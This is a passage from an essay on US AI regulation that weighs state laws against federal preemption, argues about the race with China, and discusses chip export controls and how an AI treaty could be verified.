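If nine in ten people already want guardrails, informing the rest will change little. Better understanding could still help by making the issue a higher priority. The leaders of each chamber decide which bills get a vote, and the fact that 11 bills were still waiting for one suggests that AI was not yet urgent enough. The election may have changed this, although most people voted based on other issues. The Associated Press article *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) described Senate Democrats debating how to set guardrails quickly.

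The senator, John Hickenlooper of Colorado, named AI safety as one of three priorities for winning the next presidential election in a letter to the two contenders for majority leader (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He began with young people's careers, energy bills and farmers' water, then proposed outside evaluation of models, measures against biological and cyber risks, and possibly a ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human control. This is a small piece of evidence that everyday worries can lead a politician to support rules for frontier AI. But he made the connection himself, and other senators could just as easily respond to the same worries by proposing cheaper electricity.

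People who know what a law needs to contain can also resist weak substitutes. New York's RAISE Act kept its name after the governor's changes, so a voter who knew only the name would have noticed no difference. The June draft would have replaced part of California's labelling law with voluntary standards, yet a newspaper could have truthfully reported it as "Congress acts to label AI content".

Not every preemption bill is a weak substitute for state law, however. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits, which SB 53 does not. A Californian who fears a catastrophe might reasonably prefer one national standard with audits to a state law without them, especially as most states have no such law. But California could then not go further on the same subjects if the federal rules proved too weak. Someone who knew only that the industry wanted preemption would reject the bill without making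 that comparison.

It is less clear that patience helps. Definitions and thresholds determine which companies a law covers, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that disagreements over such seemingly small details have often held up legislation. A public that demanded a law at once might have got the June draft instead of the better one that followed seven weeks later. But companies that oppose regulation can also keep asking for more time to get the details right. Voters can tell stalling from real work on the details without following every definition, by asking which part is still in dispute, who objects to it, and when there will be a vote.

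### The argument about foreign rivals

Supporters of preemption often say that state laws could make America lose its lead over China. Trump cited a race with adversaries in his order. Some people who are themselves worried about AI make a more serious version of the argument. They say that if careful countries slow down and careless ones don't, whoever takes the fewest precautions will build the most dangerous systems, and successful public pressure will have made things worse.

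How far this is true depends on the rule. Suppose one country is nine months ahead, each new model takes six months, and a law adds a month of testing before release. If companies may train the next model while inspectors test the last, each release comes a month late, and the lead falls to eight months and stays there. If they must wait for approval before they start training again, they lose another month with every model, and the lead is gone after about five years. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish plans and report incidents, so it should delay them much less than either testing rule. A halt to training would eliminate the lead in nine months.

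It is also not certain that the rival, China, is careless. Since 2023 it has required companies to register public chatbots and assess their security, although its rules are largely about political content. That same year, at Bletchley Park, it joined the United States, Britain and others in declaring that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. None of this limits what AI either country may train, but it shows that they can recognise a shared danger.

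How much a shared danger helps governments cooperate depends on what each wants most. If each would rather race whatever the other does, only a treaty with real penalties can restrain them. Governments that would rather hold back as long as the other does too mainly need a way to check that the other is doing so. Fear of losing control over AI moves governments towards holding back, because there is no gain in being first to build something nobody can control, but the hope of a decisive military advantage moves them towards racing. People who can vote in neither country can still ask their own governments to press for talks.

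Some people want to keep the careful country ahead by controlling chips. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and a larger lead would leave more time for testing. But the restrictions also encourage China to make its own chips, and may leave it less willing to negotiate. American policy has also been inconsistent. Three days before Trump signed his order against state laws, he announced that Nvidia could sell China a more powerful chip than previously allowed. Defenders say such sales keep China dependent on American technology. But selling China better chips probably narrows the lead more than asking American companies to publish their safety plans does.

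A treaty would deal with the problem more directly, but compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can use satellite images to find large data centres and estimate their electricity use, but not to tell whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. For that, they would need to enter the sites or have monitoring devices built into the hardware, and neither government has accepted either measure.

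Countries don't have to wait for a treaty to regulate foreign developers. *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Hickenlooper wants to race China and still regulate frontier models the way nuclear weapons and aeroplanes are regulated. In aviation, a foreign airline must meet American safety standards to land in America. The European Union's AI Act similarly applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever it is based. Such rules don't put domestic companies at a disadvantage in their home market, but they can't govern a model that a foreign government trains for its own army.
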